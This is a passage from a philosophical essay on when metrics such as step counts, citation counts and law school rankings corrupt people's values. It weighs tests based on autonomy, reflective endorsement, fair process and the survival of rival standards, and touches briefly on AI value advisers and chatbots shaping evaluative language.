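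Buijsman and colleagues reply that becoming alienated from one's identity through changes one doesn't notice is a problem in itself, which designers of AI systems should take into account. On the second objection, they point to evidence that large language models align with American values. They had raised this as a special concern for people from other cultures, who may adopt those values without noticing.

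Aboodi's first objection looks right about blame. Suppose two walkers have come to judge their days by steps without noticing the change. One uses an app whose designers set out to cause this and hid their aim, and the other uses a plain mechanical pedometer. Only the first has been wronged. But both have the same reason to examine how their idea of health has changed, so manipulation is not the only thing that matters. Failing to notice a change is a reason to review it, but only a weak reason to reject it, because people also pick up good values without noticing.

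The charge of cultural narrowness applies more to the vocabulary of authenticity than to the complaint that people absorb foreign values without noticing. The Tiv elders who cursed money, for example, were not worried about individual authenticity. People in many places could object to absorbing foreign values this way because it weakens their obligations to each other, even if they don't care whether each person's values are authentically her own.

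### Deception, concealment and the way out

Autonomy works best as a test when someone has been misled. The target of ten thousand steps a day is usually traced to a Japanese pedometer, sold from 1965 under a name meaning "ten-thousand-step meter". A walker who thought the figure was a medical finding may feel differently about it when she learns this. Dworkin and Christman can both explain why her earlier acceptance of the target counts for less, without needing a view about what health really is. The same applies to people misled by a company that conceals what its score leaves out, or by a school that hides its dropouts.

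The test also flags people who cannot leave. On almost any account of autonomy, the dean who resents the ranking but has to chase it is in a bad situation, yet she still holds at least part of her old standard. The applicant has lost hers completely, but on nearly every account her autonomy is intact. Pressure to comply and a change of standard can therefore occur separately, and the autonomy test mainly detects the pressure.

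Asking whether each person changed freely also does not reveal a loss that spreads across a group. For example, a law school may hire with its ranking in mind until nobody is left who would return to its old mission. Each new colleague may have joined freely and may sincerely prefer the work that the ranking rewards. The accounts of autonomy by Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman are about individuals, so they don't identify this loss, though an account of group autonomy might.

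People can also acquire a good standard without much choice. Schools make children learn to read, usually before they can see the point, and some of those children grow up to judge their days by whether they had time to read. Hardly anyone would call that corruption, even though the children never agreed to it.

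## Is it enough that people endorse the new standard on reflection?

Most adults who learned to read because a school made them would, on reflection, approve of having learned. This suggests a test by which a change of standard is legitimate if the people who underwent it would approve of the new standard on reflection, even if they did not change freely. They would have to know the relevant facts, including what the new standard leaves out, and not be tired, frightened or short of time. They would also have to accept what the standard implies in particular cases as well as the standard in general. Approval under these conditions is called reflective endorsement.

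The test asks what people *would* approve, so someone can pass it without ever having thought about her standard, or fail it despite praising that standard every day. The thriving historian who chooses her subjects by the citations she expects would certainly say she approves of her standard. It is less clear whether she would still approve under the test's conditions, and how much her approval would prove.

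### Korsgaard, Lewis and Rawls

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard notes that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. She argues that an impulse gives them a reason if they can endorse acting on it in light of their practical identity, the description under which they value themselves, such as being a mother or a scientist. The historian would ask whether she can, as a historian, endorse choosing subjects this way.

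David Lewis gives more weight to imagination in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). On his account, to value something is to want to want it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. The historian would have to imagine both careers in detail, including the long winters in the archive and the crowded conference sessions, and then ask which she wants to want.

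John Rawls described reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People begin with judgements they make calmly and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. They then revise the judgements or the principles, whichever they are less sure of, until the two agree. Suppose the historian is certain that a little-read study of one parish is better history than a widely cited polemic. She must give up either that judgement or the principle that citations show quality.

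Korsgaard, Lewis and Rawls also disagree about what approval achieves. For Korsgaard, endorsement turns an impulse into a reason. Lewis uses approval to explain what it is for something to be valuable. Rawls uses it to justify moral views, which can leave open whether those views are true. The difference matters when a metric has changed what people approve of. If things are valuable because people would approve of them, it becomes hard to say how a thorough change of this kind could make people value the wrong things. But if approval is only evidence that a standard is good, people can approve of a bad standard, and we can ask how strong the evidence is.

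### The metric may have shaped the judgement

The historian would reflect with the judgement she has acquired over twelve years of watching her citations. She might spend a quiet week with her old notes on the famine and conclude that the subject was too narrow, because few scholars would have used the work. She would know the facts and have time to consider them, but she would be weighing them by the standard under review, which brings back the earlier problem that each standard tends to favour itself.

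Requiring consistency makes the problem worse. As with Frankfurt's account of autonomy, she would pass the test more easily after the metric had changed her completely than when it had changed her halfway, because reflection would no longer reveal a mismatch between the values she professes and how she makes decisions.

Korsgaard's version has the same problem, because people's identities can change along with their standards. In a commentary printed in her book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and endorses its demands. Korsgaard replied that the code does give him obligations, but that he would have to give up his role if he reflected more deeply on his identity as a human being. Even if she is right, her reply doesn't help much with the historian, because being human doesn't oblige anyone to study famines.

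Her approval is still some evidence, since people sometimes turn against a standard that has shaped them, as Nguyen did. But it is weak evidence, for the same reason that later generations' approval of an instrument they grew up with is weak.

### Approval that does not count

The philosopher Bernard Williams faced a similar problem in politics. His *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) argues that a state must offer every subject an acceptable justification of its power. But a state can drill people into accepting its justification. Williams therefore adds what he calls the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. He thinks the principle is sound but that it is hard to decide what counts as "produced by" power.

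Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets the principle as a ban on circular belief, drawing on Williams's book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). In the book's example, people accept their instructors' claim that the social system is just, and they trust the instructors because that system gives them authority. They have no independent way to check either belief. Williams concludes that if someone finds she accepts a moral claim solely because of another person's power, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

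Because of the word "sole", the test does not discount the views of adults who learned to read at school. Compulsion produced their first acceptance of reading, but they have since found other reasons to value it in letters, contracts and novels. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* frames Williams's test as a question about what people would accept if nobody could use force on them. The equivalent question for the historian is whether she would approve of citation counts if her promotion had never depended on them.

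Aytac objects that approval can fail Williams's test even when nobody dominates the person who gives it. People may accept a power because they identify with a group that exercises it over others. For example, a professor near retirement, whom nobody assesses any more, might approve of citation counts out of pride in a department that uses them to sort its junior staff. The objection is serious if the test is meant to show when a state dominates its subjects. It matters much less here, because the professor's approval is poor evidence that citation counts are a good standard, whether or not anyone dominates him.

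Williams's principle implies only that such acceptance doesn't count in the standard's favor, not that the standard is bad. A university could pressure its staff into adopting a good standard, but the historian would then need a reason to keep it other than having accepted it.

### What the historian would have to learn

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), his study of the Frankfurt School of social philosophers, Raymond Geuss asks whether people would keep a belief if they learned how they had come to hold it. He calls beliefs that would not survive this "reflectively unacceptable". To apply his question, the historian would have to find out several things:

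- How her own criteria changed. Her old research proposals would show what she once looked for in a subject and roughly when she stopped looking for it.
- Why citation indexes exist. Eugene Garfield proposed one for science in 1955, to help researchers trace later work on an idea, including criticism of it. Ranking historians was not the purpose.
- What the counts miss in her field. Historians publish much of their best work as books, and an index built mainly from journals misses many of the citations that books contain.
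- Why her mentors were so confident. If they owed their posts to high counts, their agreement adds little, much like that of Williams's instructors.
- What happened to colleagues who disagreed. If they left or failed to win promotion, a department can be nearly unanimous without anyone having changed their mind.
- What she thinks when she has nothing at stake. She could get some idea by rating a pile of articles without seeing who wrote them or how often other scholars had cited them.

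She might learn all this and still conclude that the counts had led her to questions other historians needed answered. That would give her a reason for her standard that did not come from her university's power over her career. The agreement of everyone she respects would not by itself give her such a reason.

Learning where a standard came from can also change someone's mind for reasons that have little to do with its origin. *Ideal Speech*, a London Review of Books review of Geuss's book, distinguishes criticizing a belief as false from criticizing it for having origins people would not accept on reflection. Geuss thinks the two are easy to confuse. In his view, for example, the Marxist objection to class interests looks like a complaint about origins but is really about truth. Similarly, if the historian gives up citation counts on learning about Garfield's index, she may do so because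 she had wrongly assumed they were meant to identify good history.

The made-up figures for later generations' approval can also show how much this kind of inquiry could help. In that example, people approve of 45 of the 50 improvements and 40 of the 50 corruptions, so about 53 per cent of the changes they approve of are improvements. Suppose they learn how their approval arose and withdraw it from 5 of the improvements and 25 of the corruptions. They then approve of 40 improvements and 15 corruptions, which raises the share of improvements to about 73 per cent. The gain depends on people being more willing to withdraw approval from corruptions than from improvements. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

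### Different ways of reflecting

The historian also has to decide how to reflect, and this choice may settle the verdict. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. He argues that there are many possible idealized versions and no neutral way to choose between them.

One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he considers the book brainwashing, but afterwards he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Carlsmith asks whether the altruist's ideal self should read it. We could ask the same about spending twelve years in a department that counts citations.

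Carlsmith considers distrusting any influence that would have worked no matter what it taught. If the historian's department could just as easily have taught her to care about grant income, then the merits of citations had little to do with why she came to value them. This is a useful warning sign but a poor rule, because it would also have us distrust people's love of their home town, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there.

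Carlsmith doubts that we can choose between idealized versions of a person just by picking the one who knows all the facts. Someone who knew everything would have a mind so unlike the historian's that it is unclear why its preferences should count as hers. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who insists that he create something he cannot understand instead of a world of happy puppies. The order in which a person learns the facts might also change what she ends up valuing. And the facts don't determine how much weight to give each of two things she values for their own sake.

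She could use the kind of reflection she already favours, but she may be torn between several kinds, or the metric may have taught her which one to prefer. She could instead use the kind she would favour after reflecting well, but then she would need to know what reflecting well is before she starts. Many processes, including brainwashing, can leave people approving of the process itself, so Carlsmith calls this sort of self-approval "too cheap".

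The historian might well get different answers from Lewis and Rawls. If she imagines both careers as vividly as she can, she may be drawn back to the villagers, who have names and left letters. If she compares her judgements of particular books, she may find that she mostly admires books that other historians use, which would favour citations. Neither exercise shows which one she should follow when they disagree.

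Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealized selves as advisers and accept that the choice is their own. He adds that different kinds of reflection may still agree about a good deal. He doubts, for instance, that many versions of himself would devote their lives to eating bricks. It is also hard to imagine careful reflection leading the walker to approve of damaging her knee to reach ten thousand steps. So the test can still condemn the worst cases despite the disagreement over idealization, but it may not settle the case of the thriving historian.

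### Pursuing a value before understanding it

It also matters when people must approve of the change. If they must approve beforehand, much of education fails the test. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who work towards a value they do not yet grasp, such as a student who takes a music course because she senses that classical music has something in it she can't hear. Much of the music still bores her, so she probably couldn't give informed approval at the start.

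Callard argues that the student acts rationally, on what she calls proleptic reasons, which anticipate the reasons the student will have later. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, quotes her saying that such a reason has a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now". Its other face is fully visible only to the person the student will become. The student may keep listening for the sake of a good grade, but she knows that the grade isn't the point, and she looks to her teachers for help in hearing what she has missed.

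Some metric-driven changes work like this. A woman who buys a step counter because she wants to become someone who loves walking may walk at first to raise her step count and later because she enjoys the river. MacIntyre similarly hoped that the child in his example, who starts playing chess to win sweets, would come to play for the sake of the game.

However, Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which people pursue a kind of success whose value they can already grasp. If the historian simply wanted a higher citation count, she was ambitious, because she could fully understand that goal from the first day. She was aspiring if she had begun to feel that writing for eight specialists wasn't enough, did not know how to write for anyone else, and watched her citations for signs that other historians found her work useful. In that case, she should by now be able to say things about her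 readers that she could not have learned from the count. Callard's account can therefore defend a change that people would not have endorsed at the start if the metric was a step towards a richer standard, but not if the metric became the standard.

Almost anyone can describe a change in her values as growth after it has happened. Evidence from the time of the change is more reliable, such as whether she admitted that her reasons were incomplete or asked for help understanding what she was missing. Even someone who sincerely aspires to a new value may be mistaken, because feeling that there is something to grasp does not guarantee that there is.

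### Checking what people say against what they do

Lang writes about AI advisers that would learn a user's values and help the user live by them. When a user disowns a value the adviser has recorded, the adviser may ignore a real change of mind if it keeps the record, or accept an excuse if it defers to the user. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian tells the adviser that he doesn't mind eating meat. The record may be wrong, he may have changed his mind, or he may still hold the value but find it too hard to live up to.

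Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user work out together whether the user's values have changed. The adviser compares the values the user professes with his aspirations and his past and present conduct, and asks him to account for discrepancies. It can ask for a fuller explanation if the change is abrupt, significant and poorly motivated. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself is evidence that the old value is still there, while feeling estranged from that value is evidence of real change. Neither feeling is conclusive. The user has to show that his values have changed but does not have to defend the new ones. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser leaves its record unchanged.

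A colleague with a good memory could do much the same, and this kind of check suits application capture well. If the colleague goes through an academic's last ten decisions with him, the academic may have to explain why they all followed citations when he says he values understanding.

The check works less well when a change is slow and complete. The historian changed over twelve years, so there was no abrupt shift to explain. Her lack of regret would correctly suggest that her values have really changed, but it wouldn't show that the change was good. Lang also warns that an adviser may influence the values it is supposed to track. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, and a user who believes a false claim about her values may come to adopt those values. Lang reports no trial of the design.

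### What can the test decide?

The test gives stronger evidence against a change in values than for one. If the historian learned how she came to rely on citation counts and then wished she hadn't, that would be strong evidence of corruption, because her training and career both gave her reasons to defend the counts. Her approval counts for more if she can support it without appealing to the counts or to people who owe their positions to them, and if she reaches the same view by more than one kind of reflection. If different kinds of reflection lead her to different views, the test doesn't settle which one she should adopt, and she has to choose.

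The test also has trouble when newcomers replace older members, because there may be nobody whose own values changed. We can ask young lawyers whether they endorse the standard they learned, and some may find on reflection that they don't. But the approval of those who do is weak evidence that the profession was right to give up the old standard.

Finally, a standard can harm people who never held it. Every member of a law school might, on reflection, endorse putting the school's rank ahead of its legal clinic. The clients who relied on the clinic may never have cared about rank, and the test does not require their approval.

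## Can a fair process, or the survival of rival standards, settle the question?

Tests of autonomy and reflection concern only the people who hold a standard, not others it affects, such as the clients of a legal clinic. Two other tests concern the whole society. A change is legitimate under the first if everyone the metric affects can contest, revise and drop it. A change is a corruption under the second if it drives out rival standards and leaves people with nothing to compare the new one to.

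### Kitcher's ideal conversation

In *Naturalising Kant*, Kitcher (2022) follows Dewey in thinking that people make moral progress by identifying problems and overcoming them, usually only in part. He draws his method from three changes he considers progress: the abolition of slavery in the New World, wider opportunities for women, and the growing acceptance of same-sex love. He finds that all three were obstructed because powerful people would not listen to those they excluded and because some of the excluded had come to accept their position.

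Kitcher proposes that a society should collect complaints and start with the most urgent. It should then ask whether each complaint is justified and, if so, look for a remedy. Ideally, people would decide all this in conversations that meet three conditions:

- The participants represent every perspective found among the people the issue affects.
- They rely on information that the evidence supports well, and never on premises whose credentials are in dispute.
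- They try to enter into one another's perspectives and look for an outcome that everyone can tolerate.

In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, Kitcher calls this approach democratic contractualism and says that, unlike Kant, Rawls and Habermas, he intends it for use by real people. He admits that there is little evidence about how well such conversations work, though they have succeeded in a few places on a few issues. He uses the ideal mainly to diagnose what is wrong with existing arrangements.

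Used that way, it quickly reveals faults in the law school ranking. A conversation about the ranking would have to include the people who use legal clinics, as well as deans, applicants and employers. Anyone who claimed that highly ranked schools teach better would need evidence. The participants would need only an outcome they can tolerate, such as a ranking that counts places in clinics, even if they disagree about what makes a good law school.

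Kitcher also addresses the problem that captured people rarely complain. He thinks a society should always consider that apparently contented members of a group may have false consciousness, meaning they have absorbed the view of themselves held by the people who exclude them. He therefore wants a permanent public process for examining the ideals people live by, and social experiments in which willing participants try doing without a restriction. For example, a few history departments could hire for ten years without looking at citation counts.

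But if a society may discount people's contentment, it needs a way to recognize false consciousness. The thriving historian says she is happy choosing her subjects by citations, and her critics say the metric taught her to be happy that way. If the people in the conversation could tell who is right, they would already have answered the question of corruption. Kitcher can only reply that people should examine her case under the same three conditions, which would improve the discussion but might not end it.

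Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, asks who should take part, what role experts should have, and how Kitcher can include everyone while also requiring participants to be virtuous. Abolition shows how serious the last problem is. Many slaveholders would not have tolerated any outcome that freed the people they held. If the process needed their agreement, it would have blocked one of Kitcher's own examples of progress. If it could exclude them for not listening, someone had to decide who was listening. That was easy to decide about slaveholders, but it is much harder when a dean and a clinic director each think the other has not tried to understand.

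Slavery in the United States ended through war rather than discussion, yet its abolition was legitimate. A legitimate change therefore does not require a fair process. At most, the absence of one is a reason to examine the result more closely.

### Building a measure with the people it measures

Kitcher's conversations could be about any moral question. Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, apply a similar idea to the design of metrics. They focus on thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. "Well-being" is one, because to say that someone has it is to describe her life and approve of how it is going.

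Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers who measure an evaluative concept such as well-being have three options. Researchers can turn it into a technical term and drop the evaluation, make the value judgement themselves, or leave the judgement to a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the measure may change. The first two may be acceptable in research that is far from practical use, but they favour the third for research close to policy. A government that adopts the researchers' definition of well-being may redesign services around it, or even coerce people in its name.

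Their method is co-production, in which several kinds of expert share power over the measure. People who live with a problem know what it is like, service staff know what can be done in practice, and academics know the theories and statistics. Each group helps define the concept, connect it to a scale, and settle how to apply the scale to actual cases.

Alexandrova and Fabian tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in sudden financial difficulty and wanted to know whether it was helping them to thrive. They first surveyed the people who use its services and received 1,550 responses. A working group with equal numbers of service users, staff and academics then conducted 23 interviews, in which each member talked to people from the other groups. The academics sorted the themes, and the group debated them until it agreed on an account of thriving. Twelve more people with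 experience of hardship examined the account at a workshop, and the charity asked its users about it in a second survey. The project paid the service users the London living wage for their time.

By the time of the paper, the group had an account of thriving and some possible survey questions, but no validated scale. The charity had also decided against using a single measure for all its work. It had found standard surveys unsuitable because some were too long for a person desperate for help and others barely detected the difference its help made.

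The group did not produce a scale, but it could decide what it needed a number for, which people who live under a metric rarely can. Alexandrova and Fabian acknowledge other limits. Co-production may not suit national statistics, because the population is too large and varied for this kind of discussion. Organizations can turn participation into box-ticking or use it for public relations. Taking part once also doesn't give people lasting control, since the people who use Turn2us ten years from now will inherit a definition that others negotiated unless the charity reopens it.

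### Earthquakes and the case against alignment

Ohnesorge (2025) makes the strongest objection to such projects in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*. He uses "the alignment approach" for a family of proposals which hold that a measure is politically legitimate if its designers had to follow a procedure that brought their value judgements into line with those of stakeholders. Some would survey stakeholders, and others would involve them directly. For example, Duque, Tal and Barbic began a project with a Canadian mental health service in which scientists, staff and participants discuss the values behind a measure and revise it in light of the service's outcomes. Andrew Schroeder argues that designers should generally follow the values of the whole democratic public, because people may stop trusting science if its measures reflect the values of particular groups.

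Ohnesorge argues that all these proposals assume, without proof, that the same thing can be measured successfully in several ways, one to suit each group's values. He doubts this, because physicists took decades or centuries to find even one good scale for some quantities.

His main evidence is the measurement of earthquakes. The first widely used scales measured intensity, or how badly an earthquake shook a particular place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, which observers assigned using signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Scientists used reports from residents of earthquake regions to map which districts were most at risk, and the scale served those residents very well. But nobody could say whether a step from level 3 to level 5 was as large as a step from 7 to 9, and different signs often indicated different levels for the same earthquake in the same place.

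In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gives each earthquake a single number, its magnitude. Magnitude is the base-ten logarithm of *A*/*A*<sub>0</sub>, where *A* is the largest wave a seismograph records at a known distance and *A*<sub>0</sub> is the wave a standard shock would produce at that distance. A wave ten times as large therefore adds one to the magnitude. Keiiti Aki's later moment scale measures the physical event at the source by multiplying the area of the fault that slipped by how far it slipped and by the rigidity of the rock. Measurements of moment agree across regions and instruments, and seismologists have used them to learn about the inside of the Earth.

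To achieve this, seismologists had to change what "size" meant. It no longer referred to what an earthquake did to a town, and the new numbers were of little use for mapping danger. Ohnesorge concludes that people who favour alignment face a dilemma, because successful measurement often requires a definition that does not serve stakeholders' values. They must either accept that scientists often should not measure or give up the demand that scientists respect those values.

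Alexandrova and Fabian published their paper three years earlier, but a good reply can be drawn from it. They can accept one side of the dilemma, because they acknowledge that co-production may end in a compromise that suits only its own purpose, or in "no measure at all". They also deny that technical standards should always prevail. If patients say that a certain ability is crucial to their quality of life, and the designers of a questionnaire drop that item because its statistical properties are poor, the designers are also making a contestable choice.

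Ohnesorge's argument also does not justify most of the metrics people complain about. By his account, someone has quantified a thing only when equal differences on the scale stand for equal differences in the thing. A law school's rank fails that requirement, since the gap between first and fifth place need not equal the gap between fifty-first and fifty-fifth. He doubts that anyone has quantified well-being or mental health in this sense. Seismologists overrode residents' values and ended up measuring a physical quantity, whereas a publisher who overrides the values of applicants and clients produces only a ranked list.

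One earthquake scale is a single case, but it supports the narrower conclusion that scientists sometimes need the freedom to build a scale their neighbours would not have chosen. Their neighbours can still insist on a say in how officials use it. Residents of San Francisco can demand that building rules follow the maps of shaking without having a vote on how to calculate an earthquake's moment. Ohnesorge seems to want something similar, since he calls for a kind of legitimacy that leaves researchers free during measurement but ensures that the scale serves people in the longer run.

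He also reports that seismologists in the twenty-first century had to revive intensity scales, including reports from ordinary people, to make progress in reducing risk. They could do so because the older method had survived.

### Who controls a shared norm?

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers another test of process. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as a "capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis" in choices that another person is in a position to make. The capacity alone is enough, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and would answer to nobody. Applied to norms, the test is whether any one body has unchecked power over a standard that others share, even if it uses that power well.

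Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies Pettit's idea to the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting likely words. Monti starts from Habermas's view that people who talk seriously about how to live owe one another reasons. Each can question the other's terms, and both may change their minds about what they want. A chatbot can take part fluently in such conversations but cannot share the responsibility to give reasons. If its developers forbid certain words, it can neither use them nor argue with the rule.

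People work out what they value partly in words like "fair", "decent" or "selfish", and communities adjust what these words mean through use. Monti worries that companies or governments that run widely used chatbots could steer this vocabulary without anybody's agreement. He calls this linguistic value capture. Unlike in Nguyen's examples, the value need not be simple or numerical, because a chatbot can adapt its wording to each user. Monti thinks this power is arbitrary, both because chatbots use evaluative words erratically and because the institutions that run them do not answer to the public when, for example, they filter out certain political opinions.

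The complaint about institutions is the stronger one. A system whose leanings change from day to day may be a nuisance, but it gives nobody control over how a community talks. Monti presents domination as a risk and does not measure any change in a community's vocabulary. Competition between developers would also reduce the power of each, unless their systems all favoured the same terms.

The test fits the law school ranking better, because one publisher sets the formula. In November 2022 the law schools of Yale and Harvard said they would stop giving the publisher data, and dozens of others followed. The schools that led the protest had the least to fear from protesting. Yale's dean objected that the ranking penalized schools for supporting graduates who went into public-interest work. The publisher then gave more credit for jobs that schools fund themselves and less weight to surveys of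 reputation, but it kept ranking the schools that had withdrawn, using public data. So some schools could get the formula revised, but they could not leave the ranking.

Citation counts pass the domination test more easily, because no single body decides how much they matter. Thousands of committees do, and each could truthfully say that it only follows common practice. The historian's standard still changed. People can lose a standard even when no one dominates them, and the test does not detect that loss.

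### What a fair process can still lose

Even people who consult everyone and let nobody dominate may end up with a poorer standard. This happens in value swamping, when people set a shared target together and it crowds out the richer aims behind it. Kitcher's third condition adds to the risk in large groups, because the outcome everyone can tolerate is often the one that commits them to least. Members of a department may disagree for years about whether a strange, slow book is good history, but they can all accept counting books.

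The Turn2us project avoided much of this by keeping its working group small enough for its members to trust each other, and by refusing to use one measure everywhere. A national body would find both harder. This suggests that some standards should not go through a single shared process, however fair. People can then keep working by different standards.

### Mill and experiments in living

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought people are too fallible to settle in advance which ways of living are best, so they need "experiments of living" as well as differences of opinion. Others can then see how each way turns out. Kitcher (2012) borrows the phrase to describe the whole history of ethics, in which societies have spent tens of thousands of years trying different answers to the difficulties of living together.

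Mill worried more about custom than about tyrants. He feared that people would ask only what was usual for someone in their position, until they no longer wanted anything else. He ended his chapter on individuality by warning that people soon become "unable to conceive diversity" once they have stopped seeing it. The domination test misses this threat. An applicant who knows law schools only as a ranked list is an example of it.

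Mill saw a use for metrics. In the same book he proposed public examinations for all children, with a fine for a father whose child had not learned to read. The examinations would cover only facts and positive science, and parents would be free to choose the kind of schooling. He thought government schools, if there were any, should be one experiment among many. Three years later, under payment by results, the government tied schools' grants to examinations. Both schemes tested whether children could read, but Mill's set a minimum and let schools differ beyond it, while the government's gave every grant-aided school a reason to teach in the same way.

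Elizabeth Anderson's article "John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living" (1991) treats Mill's own youth as one of these experiments. His father had raised him on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasures differ only in amount, so that a child's game is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. At twenty Mill realized that achieving all his aims of reform would not make him happy, and he became depressed. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and afterwards he held that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He could tell from his unhappiness that something was wrong, but he needed poetry, which Bentham's theory undervalued, to find out what.

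When a rival standard disappears, people also lose evidence for judging the one that remains. While a few law schools still train lawyers for poor neighbourhoods, applicants and employers can see what that training does. Once every school has given up its distinct mission, the ranking may look sensible only because there is no alternative left to compare it with.

People also lose the means of going back, sometimes even when the evidence survives. By the 1970s, Hawaiians knew from chants and histories that their ancestors had crossed thousands of miles of ocean without instruments, but no Hawaiian still knew how. When the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* sailed to Tahiti in 1976, its navigator was Mau Piailug, from the small Micronesian island of Satawal, where people had kept up a related art. He later taught Hawaiians to navigate without instruments. If Satawal had also switched to compass and chart, written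 descriptions would not have replaced him.

A surviving rival standard might be valuable because it lets people find out whether switching was a mistake. Suppose ten schools think it 80 per cent likely that a new standard is better than their old one. Each school gains 1 unit a year by switching if they are right and loses 1 unit a year if they are wrong. If all ten switch for thirty years and nobody can tell whether it was a mistake, the expected gain is 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 300 = 180. Now suppose one school keeps the old standard for five years, after which all ten can compare the two and adopt the better one. If the new standard is better, the total gain is 295. If it is worse, the nine schools that switched lose 45 in total before going back. The expected gain is 0.8 × 295 − 0.2 × 45 = 227. On these figures, keeping one rival is worthwhile unless the schools are more than 98 per cent sure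 that the new standard is better.

The calculation assumes that the schools will agree on which standard did better. They may not, because each standard tends to look better when judged by its own criteria. But a graduate who cannot draft a lease, or a town that cannot find a lawyer, would probably count as a failure by either standard. The case for keeping rival standards is also weaker if they barely differ or will not last. Five rankings that combine the same test scores and citation data in different proportions give people very little to compare. A clinic that will close when its director retires allows a comparison now, but it will not be there if the schools later want to return to its standard.

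The survival of rival standards also doesn't show that a new standard is good. A historian may stop paying attention to her subject while a neighboring department keeps working as before. Her change can be a corruption even though others in her discipline could still notice it.

### Clocks, weights and the end of slavery

A change can drive out its rivals without being a corruption, as standard time did. In the early nineteenth century, English towns kept their own time by the sun, and Dorchester's clocks ran about ten minutes behind Greenwich. In 1858 a judge there opened his court at ten by a clock set to Greenwich time and decided a case against a defendant who had not appeared. The man arrived a little later and pointed out that he was on time by the town's clock. A higher court gave him a new trial because ten o'clock in Dorchester meant ten by local time. Parliament made Greenwich time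 the legal time of Great Britain in 1880, and hardly anyone now thinks the towns should have kept their own.

Uniform weights and measures are a similar case. The historian Ken Alder reports in *The Measure of All Things* (2002) an estimate from the time that France before the Revolution had about 250,000 different units under some 800 names. In *Measures and Men*, the historian Witold Kula shows that this variety often served the powerful. A lord who collected rent in grain could use a larger bushel or insist on heaping it. In 1789 many communities asked the king for a single weight and measure. The hide may have fitted land to families better than the acre does, but a peasant whose landlord owned the measuring vessel had good reason to want a measure that nobody in the district controlled.

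People can give up rival units with little loss because a unit is valuable mainly for being shared, and because choosing one does not settle important questions, such as how tall a good house is. Ohnesorge similarly says that choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius is not a value judgement, because it has no morally significant consequences. A shared measure also does not need a single authority in control of it. In 2018 the member states of the Metre Convention voted to redefine the kilogram, which had been the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris.

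The line between a convention and a value judgement is not always clear. China has had one official time since 1949, so in its far west the sun rises about two hours later by the clock than in Beijing. Many Uyghurs there keep a local time, and which time a person uses can be a political matter. Even so, the important question is whether people who share a scale can still disagree about what is worth doing with it. They can with a clock, but people who share a ranking of law schools have already agreed on most of what they might have disagreed about.

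Slavery is a harder case for the pluralist, because the norms upholding it were a rival standard of how people may treat each other, not a mere convention, and the world is better for their defeat. Mill has an answer, since he allowed experiments in living only "short of injury to others" and held that a person could not even sell himself into slavery. The calculation about the ten schools also gives a different result here, because some people would have had to stay enslaved so that others could go on comparing, and there was no serious chance that abolition was the mistake. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 except as a punishment for crime, was meant to remove the means of going back.

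The pluralist can add that slavery also suppressed alternatives. Many Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Abolition removed one standard but allowed some four million people to begin choosing how to live, though their former owners and later laws obstructed them. It makes more sense to ask how many people can try other ways of living than how many standards exist.

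With that amendment the test no longer condemns abolition, but to apply it people now need some prior idea of which injuries rule an experiment out and which uniformities merely help them coordinate. A metric's defenders will compare it to Greenwich time, and its critics to payment by results.

### Questions to put to a metric

Neither test depends on reading anyone's mind. Observers can answer most of the questions below from records, interviews and published rules.

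| Test | Question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal conversation | Did anyone consult the people who bear the costs but never use the score? | Lists of those consulted, such as clients as well as deans |
| Ideal conversation | What evidence links the score to its purpose, and has anyone independent checked it? | Studies that use outcomes outside the formula |
| Ideal conversation | What happened after the last serious complaint? | Changes to the metric, or reasons for refusing them |
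| Co-production | Could the people measured reject an item, or decide against having a number? | Minutes and earlier drafts |
| Co-production | When will people review the metric, and will newcomers take part? | A fixed date and a published procedure |
| Domination | Who can change the formula, and whose agreement do they need? | The publisher's rules and past revisions |
| Domination | Can a person or institution withdraw and stop receiving a score? | What happened to those who tried |
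| Rival standards | Can anyone who ignores the metric still succeed? | Careers, admissions and funding of those who do |
| Rival standards | Do the alternatives use different evidence, or recombine the same data? | The sources behind each score |
| Rival standards | Who can still judge by the old standard, and are they training anyone? | The ages and duties of the people who know how |
| Rival standards | What would go wrong if a minority used another standard? | Missed trains and failed contracts, or only a harder comparison |
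| Rival standards | Who would suffer if the old standard survived? | The people subject to it, and whether they can leave |

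## What if the system being scored can change the standard?

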